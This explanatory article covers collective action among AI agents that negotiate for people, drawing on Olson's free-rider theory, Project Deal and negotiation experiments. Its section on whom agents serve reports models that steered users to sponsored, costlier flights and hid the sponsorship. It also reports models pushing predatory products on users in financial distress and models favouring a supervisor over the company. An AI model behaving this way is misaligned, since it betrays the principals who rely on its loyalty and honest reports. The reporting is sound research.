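# Coalitions and collective action among AI agents acting on behalf of people

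## Agents, principals and the problem of acting together

A coalition of AI agents is a group of agents, each working for a different person or organisation, that agree to act jointly and share the result. The residents of a street might have their agents negotiate one broadband contract for everybody, or a dozen small shops might place a single wholesale order through theirs. Economists have long asked why people with a common interest so often fail to organise, and game theorists have worked out which groups hold together once they exist. Software can now do the negotiating, at any hour, with many parties at once and for very little money. Groups that were never worth the trouble of assembling may therefore form, including some that everyone outside them would oppose.

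### Agents and their principals

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, define AI agents as autonomous software systems that "perceive, reason, and act in digital environments" to reach goals for human principals. Their ability to act separates them from chatbots. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of an email from a co-worker. A chatbot helps the user word a reply, whereas an agent could in theory read the message, work out what the user would want to say and send the answer itself.

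A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, such as a shopper or a firm that uses an agent to deal with customers. When a shopper's agent haggles with a shop's agent, each acts for a principal who may not be watching. An agent's mandate is what its principal has authorised it to do, including any limits, such as buying a washing machine within a set budget and having it delivered by Friday. No mandate can cover every situation. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to contracts, which cannot list every contingency either, and conclude that an agent may choose differently from how its principal would have chosen. This does limited harm when an agent buys the wrong washing machine, but it matters more when an agent can commit its principal to arrangements with other people.

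By late 2026 ordinary consumers could get such agents, but few let them spend money. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September and said that it could open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. In November OpenAI added a way for its personal agents, which it calls dots, to buy things by card, with a security check on every purchase, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Visa sent 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, fifteen trips each, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba (2026) in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. Wahba also reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. Some retailers admit shopping agents and others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents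 are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compares this with the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier. Stripe's head of economic research pointed out that the technology was three months old. In nearly all of these uses, a single agent runs an errand for one person.

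### Why groups with a common interest fail to act

Some things people want, such as a cleaner river or a change in the law, are out of reach for anyone acting alone. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people who share such an interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it, though it may seem obvious that they would. Even if every member of a large group is rational and self-interested and stands to gain from the common goal, the group will not act unless something other than that gain pushes its members to.

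Olson models an industry of many small firms, such as wheat farms. All the farmers want a higher price, but as long as the price is above the cost of growing one more tonne, each does best by growing more. When they all do so, the price falls, possibly so far that the whole industry earns less than before. A farmer who foresaw this and held back would only lose income, since the price would fall anyway and the farmer would have less to sell. Olson applies the same reasoning to associations. Suppose the farmers need a lobby to win a tariff. A farmer who pays dues bears the full cost of them, but the tariff, if it comes, also protects the farmers who never paid.

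Suppose a member of a group of *n* gives up *c* to make a contribution, which brings the group a total benefit *B*, shared equally. The group as a whole gains whenever *B* is greater than *c*, but the contributor receives only *B/n* and so gains only if *B* is greater than *nc*. Any contribution whose benefit lies between *c* and *nc* therefore helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off, and that range widens as the group grows.

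The result arises because nobody can exclude non-payers. Olson calls a good collective, or public, if it cannot feasibly be withheld from some members of a group while others enjoy it. Whether a good is collective therefore depends on the group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands.

A free rider benefits from what a group achieves without contributing to it, like a flatmate who uses the washing-up liquid but never buys any. Free riding seldom works between two people, because the other person can call off the deal. But in a large group, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains, the members who contribute cannot punish the rest by stopping without harming themselves.

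Olson considers the objection that a sensible member will pay, knowing that if he stops, others will stop too and the organisation will collapse. He answers that in a large group one missing payment makes no noticeable difference, so nobody reacts. This is fairly convincing for people but less clearly so for agents, which could track every payment and withhold their own until the others have paid. Even then, an agent that withholds must be ready to let its own principal lose the good along with everyone else, and the other agents must believe that it would.

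The most telling evidence in Olson's opening chapter is that no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, even though governments can appeal to patriotism and provide the law and order on which all business depends. States rely on compulsory taxes instead. Large groups get organised either through compulsion or by offering a separate benefit that goes only to those who contribute. The online economics library Econlib takes Olson's point to be that organisers must find people a reason to contribute, not that collective action is bound to fail. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the goal to make funding it alone worthwhile, and the others then tend to let that member do so. Olson expects small groups to manage some voluntary action, though usually less than would be best for them.

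Olson's argument concerns self-interested people with economic aims, and he concedes that it is not much use for studying families, churches or charities. Neighbours who like one another may well do more for the group than it predicts, but their agents may not, because an agent whose mandate mentions only the electricity bill is exactly the kind of member Olson assumed, whatever its principal is like as a neighbour. It is also not enough for agents to help people discover that they agree, because on Olson's account a large group can be unanimous about both the goal and the means and still fail to act.

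### The costs of coming together

Many groups never reach an agreement because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing an agreement. Someone hiring a roofer, for example, has to phone around, compare quotes that cover different work, and sometimes dispute the result. Shahidi and colleagues think that agents could do this kind of work at very low marginal cost. They build on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that transaction costs shape how people organise economic life.

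An externality is a harm or benefit that a deal or other decision brings to people who took no part in it, as when a neighbour's party keeps the street awake or a well-kept front garden pleases people walking past. Cheap agents can create externalities too. When an agent can write a tailored job application for almost no money, each applicant has a reason to send many. Shahidi and colleagues point out that employers then have more applications to screen and may find it harder to pick out the right candidate.

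A holdout is someone whose consent the others need and who delays or overcharges to gain a larger share. For example, four siblings inherit a house and three want to sell, but the fourth will sign only for a bigger cut. Unlike a free rider, whose contribution the group can manage without, a holdout has leverage because the group needs their consent. Cheaper negotiation may not help with holdouts and could make them worse. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to keep bargaining for longer than people would because an agent's time costs so little, and being able to wait helps a holdout.

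### What is and is not a coalition

The members of a coalition have different principals and have agreed to act jointly and share the results. How they should divide them is a hard question, and game theorists have proposed several answers, including the core (divisions under which no subgroup would do better by leaving) and the Shapley value (each member's average contribution).

In a market there is no such agreement. On Black Friday thousands of agents may buy the same television from the same shop and together push up its price, but each acts independently and owes the others nothing. Often people need nothing more than these separate purchases. Olson observes that purely individual interests are usually best served without organisation, and that there would be no point in forming an association to play solitaire. To justify a coalition, we must first identify something that separate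 purchases cannot deliver.

A team of agents with one owner has one principal. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that users would soon be able to control several dots. If one dot books a flight and another books the hotel for the wrong night, they have failed to coordinate, but nobody's interests conflict and the owner can fix the problem with an instruction. Members of a coalition have no common owner who could do this. Because a team can look like a coalition, a dishonest owner can pass it off as the agents of many different people and collect many votes or shares.

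Cartels are harder to separate from coalitions, because a cartel has the form of a coalition. When the pricing agents of hotels in a resort agree on a minimum room rate, they have different principals, act jointly and share the proceeds. Olson lists cartels beside labour unions and farm organisations as bodies that serve a common interest of their members. He adds that a collective good for one group may be against the interest of others, as a tariff is for people who buy the industry's product. A cartel differs because its gain comes at the expense of others, here the guests who would otherwise have had competing offers, while a buying group that saves a supplier several separate journeys creates a new gain to share. Many real groups do some of both, so competition law has to distinguish cartels from other coalitions.

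The customers of a company whose agent acts for many principals at once can look like a coalition from outside, although they have never agreed to anything. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If a good part of them shopped through dots, and the company changed how dots rank sellers, many purchases would shift on the same day, much as if the buyers had organised a boycott. No customer would have decided on the shift or have a claim on any gain the company made from it. Hadfield and Koh's analysis suggests why this matters for prices. In a large market, purchasing agents' mistakes cancel out if they are independent and average zero, but not if the agents systematically favour certain marketplaces.

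### Three households

Three neighbouring households, A, B and C, each have their own agent and are thinking of buying a home battery, which stores solar power or cheap night-time electricity for use later in the day. The agents could each buy a battery separately, which would be trade, or they could form a coalition and ask installers for a better price on a single order.

The installer can refuse the discount to a household that stays out, so the discount is not a collective good in Olson's sense. The work of comparing installers is closer to one, because once A's agent has found the good ones, B and C need only ask whom to call. In a group this small, though, the others would soon notice anyone who shirked, so Olson's argument only partly applies. A more practical worry is that C might drop out after the installer has quoted for the joint order, and A and B would lose the quoted price.

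Later, a developer offers to buy the land, but only if every household sells, so any household can block the sale by holding out. The agents' record on the batteries gives them no authority here either, because a mandate to find a cheap battery does not cover selling the family home. Each principal would have to decide afresh what, if anything, their agent may agree to. The people across the road would live opposite the building site, but no agent represents them in the negotiation.

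## What it takes for an agent to represent a person

Before household A lets its agent negotiate for a battery or a house, the agent needs to know what the household wants, be loyal to it and be able to get a good deal. Loyalty here means only that the agent's choices serve its principal's interests and not somebody else's. An agent that meets only two of these requirements can still fail its principal.

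In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace that the AI company ran for its own staff, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent acted for him alone and closed the deal, but it had too little information about him. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) recounts a simulated iPhone sale in which the agent had the buyer's $500 budget and acted for nobody else. It agreed to pay $900, which was $100 below the usual price but $400 over budget.

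Loyalty can also fail on its own. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 language models to recommend one of two flights. One cost almost twice as much, but its airline paid the booking company a commission. The models could see both prices, and picking the lower one takes no skill, yet 18 of them recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. A longer interview would probably have prevented the second snowboard, and a better model might have kept to the iPhone budget, but neither change would have removed the commission.

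### What the principal wants

Since no mandate covers every situation, an agent has to act on incomplete knowledge of its principal. Hadfield and Koh point to a 2025 model by Liang, in which "AI clones" look for partners on people's behalf. A clone can search an unlimited population with almost no effort, but it copies its owner imperfectly. When many traits matter, even small errors in the copy leave people worse off than if they had met two candidates in person. This may be because the errors add up across traits, and a clone that searches widely enough will find a partner who suits the copy better than the person.

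Only a few features matter in a home battery, so household A loses little if its agent misjudges one of them. The risk is greater when the agent must also choose partners. Neighbours who share a ten-year contract may care who pays on time, who complains and who is about to move away, but few people would think to mention all of this in a short interview. A group also raises trade-offs that its members had not considered. If B and C want the installation in March and A would rather wait until summer, A's agent must guess what the delay is worth to A or ask. According to Hadfield and Koh, an agent's designers choose when it should fill such gaps itself and when it should defer to a human.

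### Sixty-nine employees and their agents

In December 2025 Anthropic let agents built on its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they might sell or buy, at what prices and in what negotiating style. The answers became the standing instructions for that employee's agent, which had $100 to spend. From then on nobody could intervene. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in Slack, the company's messaging software, without consulting the employees.

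Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants handed over the goods sold in one of the all-Opus runs, but they learned which run was real only after filling in a survey. In that run, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items.

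In the mixed runs, participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than participants with Haiku. Anthropic compared 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs, and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price, which was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent acting for the same seller got $38 from the same buyer. Items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered them, though this could be chance.

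Tougher instructions made much less difference than a better model. Some participants told their agents to start with very low offers, while others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who asked for it saved nothing. The agents could follow instructions, and one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck, as its principal had asked. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents does affect the results.

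For the survey, participants saw the outcomes of all four runs, still without knowing which model had acted for them. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

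Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise that they are worse off. The survey found no clear sign that people noticed, but with only 28 participants it could have missed a moderate preference for Opus, so it doesn't prove that they couldn't notice. However, these participants had four outcomes to compare. Someone who sells one bike through one agent sees only one price, so they have even less chance of spotting a bad deal.

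The experiment was a pilot in which employees of the company that makes the model volunteered to trade small things with colleagues. Nobody had built an agent to exploit the others. The price estimates are also based only on deals the agents chose to make, so part of Opus's advantage may come from finding better trading partners rather than from haggling. Participants were fairly satisfied with the service, and 46% said they would pay for it. But each deal was between two parties, so the experiment did not test how agents behave in groups.

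### Unequal negotiators

An earlier simulation found that stronger models get better prices. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, from electronic devices to cars and houses. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Every model played both roles against every other model and itself, for up to 30 rounds.

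One experiment measured the effect of unequal models by taking deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, as a baseline and then replacing one side with a weaker model. Weak sellers received 9.5% less on average, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, received 14% less. Weak buyers paid up to about 2% more. Because a seller's costs stay the same, its profit falls by a larger percentage than the price does. In Project Deal, by contrast, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally. That may be because buyers in the experiment could see the retail price, which gave them a ceiling, whereas second-hand goods in Project Deal, such as a ruby or a broken bike, had no list price.

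Weaker models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in almost 12% of cases, while GPT-4.1, o3 and the two DeepSeek models did so in less than 3%. Agents with generous budgets bargained less hard. Some revealed their limit to the seller, who then raised the price towards it, and a few paid more than the retail price.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues did little to tune their prompts, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer work points to the same conclusion. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses fully rational negotiators as a benchmark for agents that bargain over supply contracts. The more capable models realised more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that would have left their own side worse off.

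Knowing more does not make up for a lack of bargaining skill. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side valued. The agents took this into account early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the outcome. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), most models ignored the strength of their position. They conceded more when they had good alternatives and plenty of time than when they were desperate.

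That last flaw would hurt a coalition. Three households that order together can threaten to take a larger sale elsewhere, but the threat helps them little if their agent makes the same opening offer and concessions it would have made for one household.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, ask whether the benefits of better agents will start an arms race that favours people with more money, data and skill. A coalition could reduce this advantage by letting the member with the best agent negotiate with the installer for everybody. But the households would still have to divide the saving among themselves, and the owner of the best agent would have the advantage there too.

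### Advice or full delegation

A principal can also keep the decisions and use the agent only for advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in a bargaining game with 243 people in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, whose values differed between players and were known only to the player concerned. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, chance decided which of them made the trade. After nine turns the players kept whatever value they had gained.

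Every group played three games, each with a different form of help. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move for the player. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that had outperformed human players in games among agents. The participants did not know this. On any turn, players could also act without help.

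| | Change in the group's gains, compared with groups without AI | Share of players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 percentage points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |
| No AI | (baseline: 54% of the largest possible gain) | 21% |

People therefore preferred the form of help that did the least for their group. But the Delegate's advantage is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The average gain to individual players was smaller and even less certain. The baseline also came from an earlier study with different participants.

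The same model apparently did better as a Delegate because people did not filter its proposals. Advisor users changed 29% of the offers they had asked for, making the trade smaller more often than larger. Coach users revised their own offers only 31% of the time, and when responding to someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time. Slow responses may have contributed, since the model took more than ten seconds on average and a turn lasted only 60 seconds.

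Players who left the Delegate unused in games where it was available earned 22% more than players in the groups without AI. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that other players' Delegates had made better offers available to everybody. If so, a neighbour who refuses to use an agent might still gain from other neighbours' agents. But this difference is not statistically significant after correction either, and skilled bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves. The players also did not know when an offer came from an AI, and might have been more guarded if they had.

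The game's results don't show that people should hand over control, because it counted only chips and its players had no continuing relationship to protect. Small, even swaps may earn less in one afternoon but help neighbours trust each other for years. A wish to stay in control is also a preference, and an agent that overrides it to earn more has misunderstood its principal. As a compromise, Zhu, Thain and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the agent acts by default but the user has some time to stop it. This would suit the three households well, since they have days rather than 60 seconds to decide on a battery.

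A veto protects a principal less than it seems to, because the agent still decides what to put forward. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A user who picks one of three installers from the agent's shortlist has formal authority, but the agent has already ruled out the others.

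### Whom else the agent serves

Most people do not build their own agents, so a company with its own interests decides how their agents behave. Stocker and Lehr call agents "double agents" if they seem to serve the user but favour somebody else. They call the parties behind this, such as the provider or an advertiser, "shadow principals". Users who believe they alone control the agent have no reason to guard against this influence.

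The flight experiment shows how little pressure this can take. The booking company's instructions encouraged the models to favour the sponsoring airlines but left them free to choose. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to well-off users in 64% of cases and to poorer users in 49%. Although Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of these three models, Wu and colleagues found that it failed to disclose the sponsorship of a recommendation 98% of the time.

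In Wu and colleagues' test, the sponsor's interest shaped the answer itself, but real advertising need not work this way. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month tiers and promised to label them and keep them separate from the answers, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). Labels may matter less once agents do the buying. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that shopping agents penalise items labelled "Sponsored" but favour items the platform endorses. A seller could therefore gain more by paying for an endorsement than for an advertisement.

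An agent can also steer its user through the questions it asks. A travel agent that asks about legroom but never about price will recommend more expensive seats, even if everything it says is true. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which studies this kind of influence, also describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Participants chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books appeared in ordinary search results, which is good evidence that a chatbot can sell products. The experiments are not good evidence that participants regretted their choices, because a later choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar showed no significant drop in how much they valued it.

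Users can partly defend themselves against sponsored recommendations. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding a request of about thirty tokens cut these recommendations by a factor of 47 in open-source models and eliminated them in the OpenAI models, but this helps only users who know to add it. When the user was in financial distress and the sponsor sold a predatory product, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the product in all 200 trials.

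An agent may favour the wrong person even when no advertiser is involved. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight leading models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money immediately and paid off later. Over 5,757 trials, their recommendations tended to favour the personal interests of the supervisor they reported to, at the company's expense, although no one had told them to do this. A residents' association whose agent takes daily orders from one manager could have the same problem.

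### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Several recent proposals would extend this duty to AI. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would require a conversational agent with a conflict of interest to disclose it, eliminate it or decline to help. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty on the developer. A company would breach it by letting its interest in keeping people engaged shape the model at users' expense, even if no user was harmed. Users can seldom detect this because each answer may look helpful on its own, so the proposal includes independent reviews of how companies train and evaluate their models.

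A duty would achieve little if nobody could check whether agents meet it. Stocker and Lehr argue that transparency solves only part of the problem and that regulators also need ways to measure whom agents actually serve. Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a reviewer can measure this by giving an agent the same request with and without a sponsor and comparing the answers.

Another objection to a strict ban on conflicts of interest is that advertisements help pay for cheap access, so a ban might leave people who cannot afford a subscription with a worse agent or none at all. But if providers show advertisements only in their cheapest tiers, the people with the weakest agents may also get the least loyal ones. Disclosure alone would not help them much, because they still could not afford an agent without the conflict.

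Loyalty is also hard to define for a provider that serves both sides of a deal. Claude represented every buyer and seller in Project Deal. Each agent could do its best for its own principal, but Anthropic decided who got Opus and who got Haiku. A fiduciary rule would have to specify whether a provider must tell customers that the other side has a stronger model. Even a perfectly loyal agent may be an unreliable member of a group. If household C would do better by leaving the joint battery order, its agent will leave unless C has made a promise that the agent must keep.

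### Appointing a tougher agent

A principal sometimes gains by appointing an agent whose aims differ from its own. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about bargaining in 1960, and Hadfield and Koh apply it to AI. A principal often does better with an agent that is less desperate than the principal to reach a deal.

Suppose that a battery is worth $10,000 to household A and costs the installer $6,000 to supply. Suppose also that the two agents always split the difference, so that the price is

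*p* = (*v* + *c*) / 2,

where *v* is the most that the buyer's agent would pay and *c* is the least that the seller's agent would take. An agent that values the battery as A does would pay $8,000. If A instead appoints an agent that values the battery at only $8,000, the price falls to $7,000. A still gets a battery worth $10,000 to it and is $1,000 better off for having sent an agent that wants the battery less than A does.

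This works only if the installer believes that A will not overrule the agent. The installer can also do the same. If its own agent refuses to sell for less than $8,500, no price suits both agents and the deal falls through, although it would have brought the two sides a total of $4,000. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a preference selection game, in which principals first choose their agents' aims and the agents then bargain. Someone who hires a human agent has to take that person's aims largely as they are, but people could in principle choose an AI agent's aims freely. Hadfield and Koh therefore see a danger of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

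Schelling's point is compatible with a standard result in economics that seems to contradict it. As *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) explains, Bengt Holmström showed that a principal should give an agent more freedom the closer their preferences are. In Holmström's case, the only worry is that the agent will use knowledge the principal lacks for its own ends. Schelling's case adds an opponent who reacts to what the agent wants, so a difference in aims can help the principal. But the principal must choose that difference and benefit from it. Household A gains nothing from an agent that refuses good offers because its provider earns a commission from a rival installer.

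So far there is little evidence that people can gain an advantage by having a tough AI agent bargain for them. Aggressive instructions made no clear difference in Project Deal, but the agents on the other side could not see those instructions, and a tough agent gains its advantage only if the other side knows that it will not give way. Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews studies in which a programmed agent worked as a form of commitment, because the participants could not change course during the game. In one, people bargained more fairly through such an agent than in person, but other research found that delegation can make people more selfish and even lead them to cheat.

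Tough agents could block a deal that every member of a coalition wants. For example, each of the three households could use an agent that accepts no less than 40% of the developer's offer. Any one of these demands might be reasonable, but they add up to 120%, so the sale would fail even if all three families were eager to move.

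## Markets in which agents trade for people

Agents can coordinate through prices without making agreements with each other. Suppose forty households in a town want an electrician in the week before Christmas, but the local electricians have only ten free slots. Each household's agent asks for quotes. As the slots fill, the quotes rise, and agents whose principals can wait until January drop out. The ten slots go to the households that will pay the most, and no agent needs to know anything about the other households. However, a family with no heating may lose a slot to a richer one that wants garden lights.

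### When separate trades are enough

Separate trades work here because an electrician's visit is a private good, which only the household that pays for it receives. Having many traders also helps. If the town had a single electrician, he could charge each household almost as much as the visit was worth to it, and the households might do better by bargaining together. The visits also have few externalities, unlike a noisy heat pump that disturbs the neighbours.

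Markets can also fail to provide something that people would buy together. Suppose a company must spend $12,000 to bring fibre broadband to a street of 30 households, each of which would pay up to $600 for it. Together they would pay up to $18,000, but no household can buy its share of the work alone. The company could dig first and look for customers afterwards, but it would need at least 20 households to pay the full $600 to cover its costs. A coalition that can promise 30 customers removes the risk that too few will sign up. If the company built a flood wall instead, it could not charge households afterwards, because those that refused to pay would still be protected.

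### What agents change

Shahidi and colleagues observe that people want what an agent achieves, not the agent itself. They expect people to use agents either to make better decisions or to make similar or even worse ones with far less effort. Shopping agents could therefore be popular without choosing well.

AI agents will probably spread first where people already pay human agents or rely on matching platforms, as in housing and recruitment. Someone who buys a house once a decade deals with professionals who handle sales every week, and an AI agent could help make up for that inexperience. But selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the light in the kitchen.

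Who supplies the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent "bring-your-own" if its user takes it from site to site, and "bowling-shoe" if the platform hosting the transaction provides it, as a bowling alley provides shoes. The platform's agent needs no setup and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer users towards what the platform wants to sell and ignore offers elsewhere. This is a serious drawback for a group of buyers, because their best threat is to take a large order to a competitor.

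Human agents often charge a percentage of the deal, partly because the best ones are scarce. Software costs almost nothing to copy, which should push fees down. But if AI agents bargain better with more computing power, people will have a reason to spend more on them when more is at stake.

Agents should also make it harder for firms to profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that does not suit how much they call. It is less clear that prices will fall overall. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not. Sellers may respond to agents that search extensively by making their prices harder to compare. They may also learn from a careless agent the most its principal would pay and charge that amount.

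According to Shahidi and colleagues, some of the largest gains come from market designs that were previously too much trouble to use. One example is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. If families are looking for nursery places, each applies to its favourite nursery, and each nursery provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest. The rejected families apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone, and this continues until no rejected family has anywhere left to apply. No family and nursery would then both prefer each other to what they got, and no family could have done better by lying about its preferences.

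The procedure coordinates everyone without prices or coalitions, but it requires complete rankings, and few parents want to rank sixty nurseries. An agent could derive a ranking from a conversation about what the family needs. But if the agent misunderstands the family, the outcome will be stable only for the preferences it reported.

### When an offer costs nothing

A person or agent gains by sending an application or offer whenever

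*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *v* is what success would be worth and *c* is the cost of sending it. When *c* falls to almost zero, nearly every application is worth sending, however slim its chances.

Suppose that 100 people are looking for work and ten employers have one job each. If everyone applies to three employers, each employer receives 30 applications on average, which take five hours to read at ten minutes apiece. If everyone's agent applies to all ten, each employer receives 100 applications and needs almost 17 hours to read them, and there are still only ten jobs. Employers could have their own agents read the applications, but a carefully written letter would no longer show that the applicant really wanted the job, because every applicant's agent would write one.

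Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to use fees or limits to replace some of the effort that agents remove. They cite the web traffic company Cloudflare, which lets site owners charge automated visitors for each page. If a job is worth $5,000 more to an applicant than the alternative, a $10 fee deters someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it, who expects to gain $5, but not someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance, who expects to gain $50. Such a fee is harder on people who are short of money. A cap on applications per person would be fairer, but it works only if the platform can tell which agents belong to the same person.

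### Economies built for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider what happens when such markets join up. They use the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, and they classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody designed it and emergent if it grew as people adopted agents. It is permeable to the extent that events inside it affect the ordinary economy and vice versa.

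Anthropic's Project Deal was an intentional and barely permeable economy, since the goods were real but the budgets were tiny. Agents that buy from ordinary websites form an emergent and highly permeable economy, and Tomašev and colleagues expect this kind to prevail unless somebody intervenes. They suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, rather than a complete seal, which would prevent agents from doing anything useful for people. Building these barriers is itself a collective action problem. No single company or government can decide how permeable the economy will be, and a bank that slows its agents for safety may lose customers to one that does not.

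One cautionary example is the flash crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that has been linked to trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could intervene. Shares are unusually prone to this because traders can sell them instantly and a falling price can trigger further sales. Home batteries and haircuts are much less prone to it, but many agents may still watch the same signals. If a rumour that a furniture shop is about to fail reaches a million agents, and each cancels its principal's order as a precaution, they could bankrupt a healthy shop.

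Tomašev and colleagues propose to offset the advantage of people with better agents by giving every user the same amount of an agent currency and auctioning shared resources, such as computing power. They take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The outcome should pass his envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

For example, suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, share a car charger and each receive 100 credits a week. Ana's agent pays 70 for the evening slot and keeps 30, while Ben's pays 10 for the night slot and keeps 90. Ben may also prefer the evening, but he has no reason to envy Ana unless he would give up more than 60 credits to switch. Ana has no reason to envy Ben if the evening slot is worth at least 60 credits more to her than the night slot.

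Equal budgets do not make the agents equally good at bidding, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, and the auction leaves out anyone who has no agent or does not want one. The auction can also pass the envy test and still seem unfair. If Ana works night shifts and can only charge her car in the evening, she pays 70 credits every week for a need she did not choose.

Another proposal is for "mission economies", in which rewards steer agents towards a public goal such as reducing plastic waste. A city could pay agents credits for each tonne of waste they arrange to have collected. Tomašev and colleagues cite Kirchherr and colleagues, who argue that such missions, with or without AI agents, rely too much on direction from the top, favour particular industries and harm other goals. Agents may also earn the reward without serving its purpose, for instance if their principals drop litter so that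 it can be collected.

The more basic difficulty is funding the rewards. A reward gives each agent a separate reason to contribute, which is what Olson said large groups need. But everyone enjoys the cleaner streets whether or not they paid into the reward fund, so people can free-ride on the fund itself. A mission economy can organise the work once a government or a coalition has raised the money.

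### Two holidays and one flat

Tomašev and colleagues describe two users who want the same holiday accommodation on the same dates. One user's agent gives up the accommodation, and the other user's agent pays it in agent currency, which the first agent can later spend on something that matters more to its user. They give no figures, so suppose that Ana and Ben both want a flat by the beach, and that their agents value the options as follows, in credits after subtracting the rent.

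| | Beach flat | Next-best hotel | Loss from missing the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Ben | 120 | 40 | 80 |

If Ana's agent has already booked the flat, Ana has 100 and Ben has 40. Her agent should give up the flat for anything above 30 credits, and Ben's should be willing to pay anything below 80. If they settle on 55, halfway between, Ana gets the hotel and 55 credits, worth 125 in total. Ben gets a flat worth 120 and pays 55, which leaves him with 65. This single trade makes each of them 25 credits better off.

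If Ben's agent had booked first, Ben would have kept the flat, because Ana would pay at most 30 for it and he would want at least 80. Ben ends up with the flat either way, but Ana gets 55 credits only if her agent books first. This gives agents a reason to book early even for people who do not want to travel. If cancellation is free, they could reserve flats just to resell them, as ticket touts do.

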